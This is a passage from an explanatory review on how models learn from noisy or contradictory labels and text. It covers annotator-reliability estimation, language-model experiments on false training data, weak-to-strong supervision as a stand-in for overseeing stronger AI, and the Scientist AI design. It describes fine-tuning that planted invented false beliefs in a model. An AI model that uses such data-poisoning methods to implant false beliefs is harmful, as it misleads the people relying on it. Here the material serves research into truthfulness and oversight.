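| One layer | Estimated from Freebase | 0.063 | 0.630 |
| Two layers | Estimated from Freebase | 0.054 | 0.693 |

Starting from Freebase helped much more than separating the two kinds of error. Some of this gain may be circular, since Freebase also supplied most of the test answers. The result is still consistent with the earlier examples, in which more than one explanation fit the pattern of agreement and outside knowledge made it possible to choose between them.

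The model estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, limited to those from which it estimated that the programs had correctly extracted at least five triples. The researchers then checked by hand 100 randomly chosen websites with scores above 0.9, and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the others failed because the sampled facts were trivial, such as the language of films on a site about Hindi cinema. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank (a measure of a page's importance based on the links to it) above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy. Nobody checked a sample of low-scoring sites in the same way, so the test does not show how often the model gives accurate sites low scores.

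### Detecting copied facts

Like the Dawid–Skene model, Knowledge-Based Trust assumes that sources are independent, even though many websites copy from others. In 2009, Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava published a method for detecting copying. It relies on shared mistakes being much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers.

Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and a question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Both sources give the right answer 64% of the time if they are independent and 80% of the time if one copies the other, so a shared right answer is only 1.25 times as likely under copying. Both give one particular wrong answer 0.04% of the time if they are independent and 2% of the time if one copies the other, so that shared wrong answer is 50 times as likely under copying.

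Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying when there are few ways to be wrong or when one wrong answer is popular. For true-or-false claims, a shared mistake is only five times as likely under copying as under independence. If each source gives a common misconception 10% of the time, a match on it is ten times as likely under copying, compared with 50 times for an unusual mistake. The mistakes also aren't known at the start, so the method has to estimate the truth, the sources' accuracy and the copying together.

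Dong and colleagues left copying out of the 2015 model because they could not yet detect it among billions of sources.

### Panels of language models

Language models can also serve as annotators. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimate how reliable each model in a panel is from the models' answers alone. They simplify the Dawid–Skene model by giving each language model a single accuracy and treating all wrong answers to a question as equally likely.

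With three or more possible answers, this simplification can rule out the reversed explanation. Models that are always wrong on true-or-false questions agree with each other perfectly, but with four options their wrong answers are scattered. Suppose there are K options, and the accuracies of three models exceed chance (1/K) by α, β and γ. The share of questions on which all three give the same answer then includes the term

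αβγ · K(K − 2)/(K − 1)².

This is zero when K = 2, and for larger K its sign shows whether the models are better or worse than chance. Rozza and colleagues prove that the accuracies are identifiable if at least three models differ from chance, even when all of them are worse than chance. The proof depends on wrong answers being scattered, so it does not cover models that tend to give the same wrong answer.

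The researchers tested nine small models, each with at most three billion parameters, on 1,560 questions about school and professional subjects, mathematics, science and common sense. The models' individual accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%. The researchers sampled eight answers from each model to each question, and gave each model a weight that increases with its estimated accuracy and is negative if that accuracy is below chance.

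| Method | Uses correct answers to set weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 63.0 |
| Equal weight for every model's sampled answers | No | 71.4 |
| Best single model | No weights | 75.0 |
| Weights from measured accuracies | Yes | 76.2 |
| Weights from agreement alone | No | 76.9 |

The difference between the last two rows is within the statistical uncertainty once the resampling includes refitting the models. Most of the panel's gain over the best single model came from the 120 mathematics problems, where that model was relatively weak and the panel scored 20 points higher. On the science and common-sense questions, the panel did about as well as that model.

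The estimates can also go badly wrong. When Rozza and colleagues used only one answer per model, another solution made the observed answers more probable than the solution they reported did. It gave the strongest models very low accuracies, and using its estimates to choose answers got only about 9% of questions right. EM avoided this solution when every model started with an estimated accuracy of 0.6, but reached it on all ten splits of the data when the starting value was 0.3. The identifiability theorem does not prevent this, because it assumes that the model of the errors is correct. Getting the sensible result therefore depends partly on assuming at the start that the models are fairly reliable.

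Panels of three models were especially prone to collapse. When the method counted each model's eight samples as a single piece of evidence, it collapsed on 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels, with an average accuracy of 15.8%. Counting the samples separately prevented collapse on every panel when the method started from its default values. Another safeguard, which needs no correct answers, is to flag any panel whose final answers match the models' most common answer less than 40% of the time. This caught 54 of the 58 collapsed panels and wrongly flagged two of the other 26.

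Rozza and colleagues also used the correct answers to measure whether the models erred independently. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than independent errors would predict. The excess was 10.3 percentage points for models from the same family and 11.6 points for models from different families. Among these nine models, therefore, choosing models from different developers did not make their mistakes more independent.

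The shared mistakes probably contribute to the panel's overconfidence. Its average confidence was 99.1%, but it was right only 76.9% of the time. The researchers also tested two other label-free estimators, which overestimated the models' accuracies by 10 and 14 percentage points on average, as expected from the example of shared difficulty. Both still ranked the models almost correctly. To allow for shared mistakes, Rozza and colleagues added a second hidden variable for each question, a tempting wrong answer that several models might choose together. With sampled answers, this lowered accuracy by about half a point.

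## Experiments on language models trained on contradictory text

The theory of noisy labels predicts what a language model learns from text in which people give conflicting answers to the same question. Researchers have tested parts of that prediction by adding errors to the training text themselves, so they knew which statements were false and how the errors were produced.

### Assertions as labels

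| Label-noise learning | Training on text |
|---|---|
| Item | A claim or question |
| Label | An assertion about it |
| Annotator | A source, such as a person or website |
| Transition matrix T | How often sources assert each answer, given the true one |
| Uncorrected cross-entropy | Next-word prediction |
| Noisy posterior η̃ | How often sources would write each answer |

Next-word prediction is the uncorrected training described at the start, so its optimum is what sources would write. Unlike an anonymous label, however, an assertion comes with surrounding words that hint at who is writing. With unlimited text, the best prediction is an average over the possible sources m,

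P(answer j | claim, context) = Σₘ P(m | context) η̃ⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾,

where η̃⁽ᵐ⁾ is the distribution of answers that source m would give.

Suppose a claim is certainly true. Encyclopedias assert it 95% of the times they address it, and a conspiracy forum asserts it 10% of the time. If the context fits both sources equally well, the best prediction is a 52.5% chance that the text asserts the claim. That chance is 86.5% if the context points to the encyclopedia with 90% probability and 18.5% if it points to the forum with 90% probability, even though the claim is true in every case.

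The correspondence is also inexact because a question has no fixed list of answers and each answer has many wordings, so T has no definite size. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, study an abstract version of text generation without labels. They prove that a single invalid example can make some otherwise solvable problems unsolvable within a time limit that does not depend on the order of the examples.

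Sources also choose what to discuss, whereas an annotator labels whatever comes next. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people accept a true claim and 100 reject it, but 1% of those who accept it and 20% of those who reject it write about it. The text then contains 9 assertions and 20 denials, so 31% of the statements are correct although 90% of the people are. The same problem arises when experts check only suspicious labels, except that in real text nobody knows the rates at which people chose to write.

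### A measure that does not reward scattered errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears with two worked solutions, one correct and one wrong, so correct solutions have no advantage in frequency or format.

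The wrong solutions come in two kinds. A random error replaces one step with a plausible miscalculation, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. A coherent error follows one false rule on every problem of a type, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one false solution. This test favours the correct side whenever the errors vary. The false answer to a problem in this corpus could take 12 forms on average. A model that only reproduces frequencies could give the correct answer 50% and each false one about 4%, and it would then win every comparison without any preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore sums over every false answer that the error generator could have produced:

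share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)).

A model that reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the errors take. The table shows averages over four training runs. The last column uses only problems whose correct and false solutions have the same length, because the coherent false solutions are slightly shorter and models assign more probability to shorter text.

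| Model size (parameters) | Pairwise test, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 49.3 |

When the errors were random, the largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer, nine points more than that answer's frequency in the training text. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution, assigned it 59.4%. The pairwise test exaggerates the effect about fourfold, since its result of 87.4% is 37 points above chance. When the wrong answers followed coherent rules, the correct answer's share stayed close to 50% at every model size.

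The small models' low shares are not evidence of a preference for falsehood. On a related corpus with no false answers, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability, while the 86-million-parameter model gave it 99.7%. Small models spread probability over strings absent from their training data, which lowers the share and could also hide a small preference for the truth.

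### What the transition matrix predicts

If the correct answer is treated as the true class and the written answer as the label, random errors give a row of T with 0.5 on the correct answer and about 0.04 on each wrong one, which is diagonally dominant by a wide margin. If the wrong answers are equally likely, the correct one stays the most common until about 92% of the solutions are wrong. Below that level, a model that has learned η̃ perfectly would be correct whenever it gives its most likely answer.

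A coherent rule gives each problem a single wrong answer, so the row of T has two entries of 0.5. T is no longer diagonally dominant, and the labels don't favour either answer. Krestnikov then made the false rule more common in the second corpus. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred it in 90%.

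The accuracy of generated answers also fits the explanation that random errors lose to the correct answer because they are divided among many different wrong answers. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems when always choosing the most likely next character, and models trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. The gap also appeared at 3.5 million parameters (31.1% against 20.8%), where the share shows no preference for the truth.

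A model that had learned η̃ would score exactly 50% for both kinds of error, so diagonal dominance does not explain why the share exceeds 50%. Early learning may explain it, since the correct solutions follow one rule and the random errors do not, but Krestnikov did not test this.

The correct answer's excess over its frequency grew from 11.6 points with two random errors per correct solution (44.9% against 33.3%) to 16.1 points with four (36.1% against 20%). Part of that growth comes from differences in solution length. On problems with solutions of equal length, the excess was 7.3 points with one error per correct solution, 7.6 with two and 11.4 with four. Each of these figures comes from two training runs.

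### False answers that follow a pattern

In the next experiment, Krestnikov kept the set of possible false answers fixed and varied how easily a model could predict which one would appear. Each false answer is the correct product plus an offset, so a false answer to 12 × 7 might be 84 plus 3. In the "learnable" version, the last digit of one visible number determines the offset through a fixed lookup table of ten entries. In harder versions, the offset depends on the sum of two or three last digits, or on all the numbers in the problem. The table shows the correct answer's share on new problems.

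| What determines the false answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.9 | 49.3 |
| One digit | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| Sum of two digits | 49.2 | not run |
| Sum of three digits | 48.8 | not run |
| All the numbers (no model learned this) | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| No false answers in the corpus | 97.2 | 99.0 |

This is instance-dependent noise, in which the item itself determines the error. If a model cannot learn the pattern, the errors are effectively scattered for it, and the correct answer keeps an advantage. If a model partly learns the pattern, it gives the correct answer less probability than that answer's frequency in the training text. Even then, at 474 million parameters, the correct answer received 65.1% of the combined probability of the correct answer and the false answer that the pattern produces.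 Its share of the total probability fell below 50% because the model also gave probability to other false answers.

Krestnikov does not claim the models came to prefer the false pattern. A share below 50% could also mean they were less sure of the correct arithmetic, and the saved results don't show which explanation is right. The corpora with random errors also contained different problems from those with learnable errors.

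### The claims Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the paper argued that language models favour truth because a true system is shorter to describe than a false one, so that training, which amounts to compressing the text, keeps it. The current version withdraws three claims:

- A false system loses more probability the longer its description. In one test, each problem's wrong answer came from one of several false rules chosen at random. Going from one rule to two raised accuracy on the pairwise test from 47% to 79%, but the share moved only from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules it was 38.7%. In another test, a single false rule stored between 1 and 64 constants, and the share at 86 million parameters did not rise with the number of constants.
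- Models score below chance against coherent errors. The shorter false solutions explain this.
- The preference for truth exists at every model size.

Coherence alone does not determine whether an error survives. A rule that adds the same constant to the first multiplication in every problem is fully coherent, yet the correct answer got 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, a result that remains unexplained.

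Krestnikov also tested ordinary text by consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs (every "France" became "Japan"). The models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out this kind of error either. Random replacements cannot be measured in a comparable way, because there are too many possible false paragraphs to list.

### Common misconceptions and personas

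Real misconceptions resemble coherent errors, because many people give the same wrong answer. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around such misconceptions, and showed that language models repeat them. Uncorrected training should produce this result when the most common answer in the text is false.

That account did not explain why other researchers could read from a model's internal activations whether a statement was true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn to recognise groups of sources. Writers who are accurate on one topic tend to be accurate on others and to share features such as a formal style. A model can therefore predict the answer better if it infers from the context which group is writing. The inferred group, which they call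 a persona, then affects how truthful the model's answers are.

Researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Alpaca, an instruction-following model, as it read a TruthfulQA question, before it answered. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%, better than guessing. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on other questions about unrelated facts. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

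| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |

The improvement on unrelated TruthfulQA questions was large, but some of it may come from the format of the questions. Joshi and colleagues note that many of them contain a false assumption, so "no" is often correct. On the separate set of misconceptions, the gain from true answers was within the margin of error.

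One controlled experiment used invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, two agents used the true meanings of nearly all operators and two used the false ones. In another, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. A classifier trained on half the operators predicted whether the model would answer truthfully on the other half far more reliably when the model was trained on the first corpus. An internal signal for truth thus depended on some sources being reliable across topics. In label-noise terms, an annotator's error rates had to carry over from one kind of item to another.

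Newer systems score much higher on TruthfulQA. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports 85.0 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, when the model rewrote its answers using retrieved documents. Adding a step that judged the documents' trustworthiness before the rewrite raised the score only to 85.2. The questions have been public since 2021, so a high score is weak evidence that a model resists misconceptions in general.

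### Errors that cluster in a document

Under the persona hypothesis, a model identifies a source by its style or other shared features. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can develop a truth signal without such clues, as long as false statements tend to appear together.

The first evidence comes from about 2,900 news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. They marked about 2.1% of the events as certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article both received this label about twice as often as they would if the labels were independent. The evidence is indirect because the labels record what an article presents as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place also counts as "false".

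Their artificial training text shows why clustering matters. Each example states one attribute for each of two subjects, as in "France's capital is Paris. Churchill's nationality is British." With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If a model that knows the facts sees that the first attribute is wrong, it can infer that the second is random and should stop predicting the correct one.

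With ρ = 0.99 and 512 possible attributes, the probability of the correct second attribute falls from about 99% to 1 in 512 after one false statement. When there are many attributes, tracking this hidden truth value lowers the average loss by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second attribute. This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. The saving gives training a reason to develop an internal signal for truth even though nobody has labelled any statement true or false.

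Small transformers (the network design behind current language models) trained on this text memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and predicted the correct attribute after both true and false statements. A linear classifier could not separate true from false examples in the networks' activations until about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the networks stopped predicting the correct attribute after false statements. No such separation appeared when every training statement was true.

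Ravfogel and colleagues trace the signal to a comparison between the stored attribute and the one in the text. When the two match, their contributions to the activations largely cancel, and normalisation then rescales what remains, making the next prediction more confident. When they do not match, the contributions remain and the next prediction is less confident.

The same two phases appeared in small transformers trained on ordinary sentences from a collection of simple facts. In Llama-3-8B, which Meta had already trained on general text, placing two false sentences before a fact, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false sentences tended to raise the correct answer's probability again.

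The signal depends on the model having already learned the correct answer, which it does because that answer is the most frequent. Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their experiments as each subject's most frequent attribute, and their false statements are random, so T is strongly diagonally dominant. If most of the text repeated the same misconception, the same mechanism would mark correct statements as false and lower the model's confidence in whatever followed them.

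### Learning which sources are reliable

A model could also learn how reliable a named source is and apply that to new statements. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The first stage of training contained questions and answers about these aliases (such as "What did xyz do? Queen") and separate statements of what each alias meant. Each statement began with one of two random tags, which represented two sources. Statements with the first tag were always consistent with the questions and answers, and statements with the second never were.

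The second stage introduced new aliases only through tagged statements. The model then answered questions about these aliases better when the statements had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with new random strings. Nothing in the second stage rewarded treating the two tags differently, so the first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source.

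This resembles estimating a separate T for each annotator, with the questions and answers as a reference. The model's estimate also depended on how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated the two tags alike. At 95% reliability, it relied more on the tag than on the evidence for a particular alias, so a wrong statement from the usually reliable source influenced it more than a correct one from the usually unreliable source.

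The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened as each training step averaged over more examples and effectively disappeared when a step covered the full dataset, although overall performance also fell. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that training aligned the updates from reliable statements with those from the matching questions, but they have no conclusive explanation.

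When asked directly what an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on those with the reliable tag. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from discounting the bad source rather than favouring the good one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not get this result when they combined the two stages, and they say they cannot explain it. They used artificial data throughout and warn that sources which support each other's false claims, such as conspiracy theories, could look reliable. Agreement would then be mistaken for accuracy, as with annotators who copy each other.

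*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the finding as inference to the best explanation, in which the reliability of the source is the hypothesis that explains the questions and answers. Other experiments show how fragile such inference is:

- **Warnings in the training text.** *Negation Neglect* describes fine-tuning a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, on documents that present an invented claim and repeatedly warn that it is false, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint. The average rate at which the model endorsed such claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Given the same documents in a prompt, models recognised the claims as false.
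- **Contradictory sources in a prompt.** Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open-weight models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible information could reverse this. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently followed the trustworthy source when two sources disagreed, and some models favoured whichever source came first or last.
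- **Stated error rates.** *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the answer of a predictor that is right with a stated probability p and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. By Bayes' rule, this answer should change the log-odds of the option it names by log(3p/(1 − p)). The change is zero at p = 25%, and at p = 0 the option is impossible. Both models still moved towards the predictor's answer in both cases.

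The last experiment gave the models the predictor's transition matrix in words, so they did not have to estimate it, but they still failed to apply the correction. The fine-tuning result suggests that adding labels to false text may not neutralise it. The fine-tuning setup differs from that of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose models had many examples showing that the second source was wrong. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. The model then showed better learning of "is" statements on questions about what an alias stood for, but not on questions about the person's attributes. The next section covers another option, building truth into the model as a separate variable.

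### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a large model on imperfect labels from a smaller, less capable one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that know more than they do. The larger model often became more accurate than the smaller one, an effect they call weak-to-strong generalisation.

Something must keep a student that does better than its supervisor from reaching the training optimum, so this result only appears to contradict the claim that training converges to the annotators.

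Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what this is in a simple case where the student is a linear model and the loss is squared error. The student can reproduce only part of any set of labels, such as the part that depends on the features it uses. Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student's error is then

A + (the representable part of the supervisor's error),

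where A is the error the student would have after training on correct labels. The student beats the supervisor when the part it cannot represent is larger than A.

An example from the paper shows why the supervisor's labels alone are not enough to determine whether this holds. Each item has three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is always 2u + z + v, but the student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z.

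| True value | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training makes matters worse in the first case and helps in the second. The labels are the same in both, so collecting more of them cannot show which case applies. Li and Cai prove that this limit also applies to choosing between several supervisors. The supervisors' agreement with each other does not determine which of them a given student should learn from, and a supervisor with a larger error can be the better teacher if the student cannot represent most of that error. A modest number of correct labels is enough to choose the right supervisor, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors are being compared, not on the size of the student's representation.

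The formula is less encouraging for a large language model, which can represent almost any systematic mistake its supervisor makes. Any advantage over the supervisor must then come from limits on training or from what the model already knows. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three such sources in simple models. The student can compensate for a supervisor that overfitted its own data. Its constraints can suit the true pattern better than the supervisor's do. It can also learn the easy features of a task from the supervisor while drawing on its earlier training for the hard ones.

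*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined how existing knowledge affects what a student model learns from a supervisor model, using 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. In its example, a student that is 60% accurate learns from a supervisor that is 70% accurate and ends at 75%. This is possible if the student is right on many items that the supervisor gets wrong. Li and Cai cite these experiments as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models' knowledge complements each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. If both models have learned the same misconception from similar text, the student cannot correct the supervisor's error.

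*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained by weaker models also remain worse than students trained on correct labels. It cites earlier evidence that learning can fail entirely when the data differ from what the supervisor knows and the supervisor is confident in its wrong labels. Its remedy is a form of sample selection, in which a small network uses a model's internal activations to estimate which of the supervisor's labels are correct, so that training can leave out the rest.

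## World models that treat truth as a hidden variable behind assertions

A model trained to predict the next word learns what people would write, and warnings in the text that a claim is false may not stop the model from absorbing it. An alternative is to give the model one variable for what a source said and another for whether it is true. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a system of this kind, called Scientist AI, in 2025, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version and argues that its answers would be accurate. The argument's premises closely resemble the conditions of label-noise learning.

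### Facts, assertions and the truth variable

The system has a yes-or-no variable for each statement, meaning a sentence that is either true or false. Before training, a program converts the source text into two kinds of records. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven theorem. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date. If the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the record of that statement would be true even though the claim is false.

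*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) treats most text, even the claims in scientific papers, as communication acts. Greetings and expressions of taste are included because "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true.

A neural network then learns to estimate how probable y is, given x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ. The calculation starts from a prior that gives some probability to every causal model of the world (a program describing how some facts bring about others) and favours short programs. The n records then raise the probability of the models that predicted them well and lower that of the others. The estimate is the average of the models' estimates, weighted by these probabilities. Computing Pₙ exactly is impossible in practice, so the network approximates it.

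Users can ask this network whether a given source would assert X or whether X is true. The first answer depends on the source, as in the earlier example of an encyclopedia and a conspiracy forum. The second question doesn't involve a source, so its answer should change only if the context contains evidence about X.

Factual observations are scarce outside mathematics and science, so the network would get little training on such questions in other fields. The design therefore adds a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. If a source asserted X, one of the hidden statements must be "X is true", and others might concern the source's motives. The network estimates the probability of each hidden statement, and training adjusts these estimates so that together they predict the records.

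### A form of forward correction

For a single assertion, this procedure resembles forward correction with an unknown transition matrix T. Suppose speakers behave like the cautious raters of the running example, who accept 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If the network assigns X a probability η of being true, it should predict an assertion of X with probability 0.1 + 0.6η. If η is 0.6 and a speaker asserts X, the probability that X is true rises to 0.42/0.46, or about 0.91. The network can use the metadata to learn separate error rates for each source, as in the models of several annotators.

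A network can include the truth variable without using it. Suppose it gives a speaker a 46% probability of asserting X whether or not X is true. It predicts single statements just as well, but the truth variable has no influence on its predictions. In matrix terms, the two rows of T are identical, so T has no inverse. The accuracy argument therefore needs further premises to explain why truth should affect the predictions and why the data should reveal how.

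| Premise | What it requires | Closest label-noise condition | Status in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualization | Every record is a verified fact or an attributed claim | Knowing which labels are trustworthy and who gave the others | Requirement |
| Truth variable | "X is true" is among the explanations of any assertion of X | A separate variable for the clean label | Requirement |
| Factual latent dominance | The most probable causal models explain assertions largely through facts | An invertible T, so that answers depend on the true class | Assumption to test |
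| Semantic anchoring | "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning | Diagonal dominance, which settles which hidden class is "true" | Argument for an assumption to test |
| Informative data | The records eventually reveal all that observation can reveal about the causal model | Unlimited data, which identify T only with anchor points or an audit | Requirement |

Bengio and colleagues call two of these points "empirical adequacy premises", which they do not claim to have proved and say anyone building the system should test. The first is that facts dominate the explanations. The second is that the network gives statements their intended meaning, which semantic anchoring is supposed to ensure.

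### Errors in the verified facts

Contextualization replaces a sentence that may be false with a record that is certainly true, so the posterior is well defined. It also separates the trusted labels from the rest, which gold loss correction also requires.

In the fine-tuning experiment, a language model came to endorse invented claims even though the documents repeatedly called them false, so labelling a claim as someone's opinion might not work either. However, that model was trained only to predict the documents' words, whereas this design gives each claim its own truth variable. The design also rules out starting from a pretrained language model, which may already confuse what people assert with what is true. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that tags alone would work, but it does not show whether a truth variable would help.

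A second objection is that the trusted records may contain mistakes. The posterior conditions on factual observations being true, so a false one gets a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. False records also distort the estimates of every source's reliability. If 2% of the "facts" are wrong, a source that is always right appears to be right 98% of the time, while a source that makes the same mistakes as the checkers appears perfect.

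Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, because the pipeline treats a record as a communication act unless there is a measurement or proof. They recommend data-quality checks and more cautious answers in safety-critical uses. They specify what the pipeline must achieve but give no algorithm for it, so the error rate is unknown.

### Facts or common opinion

Factual latent dominance is the claim that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will usually give facts a central role in explaining what people say. Bengio and colleagues offer three reasons. First, states of the world generally cause beliefs, and beliefs cause assertions, so a model that includes the facts should predict assertions better. Second, one fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain statements by many people in many settings. Third, facts constrain each other, since people can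 make contradictory claims but those claims cannot both be true.

Suppose half of all claims are true, and ten speakers independently say whether each claim is true, each being right 90% of the time. A model that treats the ten statements as unrelated needs 10 bits per claim to encode them. A model with one hidden variable per claim needs about 5.7 bits, because the variable predicts most of the statements. Over many claims, this saving would easily exceed the extra bits needed to describe the more complicated model.

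But the shorter encoding does not show that the hidden variable is truth. Suppose that common opinion is right about 80% of claims, and each speaker states the common opinion 90% of the time. The statements form the same pattern as before, and a hidden variable still shortens the encoding to 5.7 bits, but it now represents common opinion. If the network treats this variable as "X is true", it predicts the statements just as well but is wrong about a fifth of the claims. When nine of the ten speakers agree, it computes odds of 43 million to one that they are right, although the real odds are about four to one. The same problem arises when annotators copy each other or share a misconception.

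The defence is that a model can also learn from measurements. Where these exist, the variable for "X is true" must match them, and a variable for common opinion would fail on a fifth of the measured claims. The Explainer can also include both variables, with facts influencing opinion and opinion influencing statements. Bengio and colleagues allow for this, since they expect factual variables to be central but not the only ones. The compression argument is therefore strong evidence that a good model needs some shared cause behind people's statements. Showing that this cause is the truth requires evidence from outside the statements, which may be missing for the questions people disagree about most.

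### What fixes the meaning of "true"

Models of several annotators can often recover the hidden classes but not which class is which, so they may swap "true" and "false". Semantic anchoring is the argument for why Scientist AI should avoid this swap. The same words name a hidden fact and appear in people's assertions of it, and the network has to use them consistently across paraphrases, translations, contradictions, logical consequences and measurements. A different meaning from the ordinary one would require a longer description, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to fit the evidence too poorly to justify the extra length.

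Logical constraints can supply information that ordinary label-noise methods lack. Suppose people respond separately to a claim and its negation, and the cautious error rates apply to both. A claim with η = 0.6 is accepted 46% of the time. Its negation, which has a 40% chance of being true, is accepted 34% of the time. The two rates add up to 80%, as they would for any value of η, whereas those of perfect raters would add up to 100%.

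This total equals the acceptance rate for true claims plus the rate for false ones, and half of it, 40%, is the best cut-off. The constraint therefore identifies the correct decision for every claim without any verified answers. It also nearly determines the probabilities. Because the claims' acceptance rates range from 10% to 70%, the claim at 46% must have a probability of being true between 0.575 and 0.6.

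The method corrects a general reluctance to accept claims, but it doesn't detect misconceptions. People who wrongly believe X will also reject its negation, so their answers to the two questions are consistent. Deductions may reveal a problem when people hold incompatible beliefs, but they don't show which are false.

Asked at his 2025 talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the hidden variables, which might drift during training. He had arguments that it should not drift, but could not completely rule it out. The 2026 paper adds that a network uncertain about a statement's meaning should give a less certain answer. That would help when the ambiguity is visible, but not if the network had consistently learned to treat "true" as "widely believed", because nothing would make it uncertain.

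### What counts as informative data

The paper's last premise concerns the evidence itself. If W is the causal model, Dₙ the data and O everything observable, the requirement is that

I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W) as n grows,

where I is mutual information, the average amount that learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Roughly, the records must eventually reveal as much about how the world works as all possible observations would.

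The set O contains what someone might directly observe and whatever follows deductively from it. It includes people's statements, but it includes the truth of a claim only if someone might check or deduce it. Bengio and colleagues give people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as examples of what O excludes. If nobody ever checks a group of claims, the data can fully satisfy the requirement and still leave the speakers' error rates undetermined, because no observation in O would determine them. The premise guarantees plenty of evidence of the available kinds, which is weaker than having anchor points or an audited sample.

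Bengio and colleagues argue that, given unlimited data, the network's true-or-false decisions about observable statements that follow from the data approach those of the posterior. Most interesting claims are not of this kind, but the network can instead judge statements about the posterior, such as "the probability of X lies between 0.8 and 0.9". The prior and the data determine whether such a statement is true, even if nobody can discover whether X itself is true. A network that judges these statements correctly reports the posterior correctly, but the posterior may still be a poor guide to X.

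### Averaging over unknown error rates

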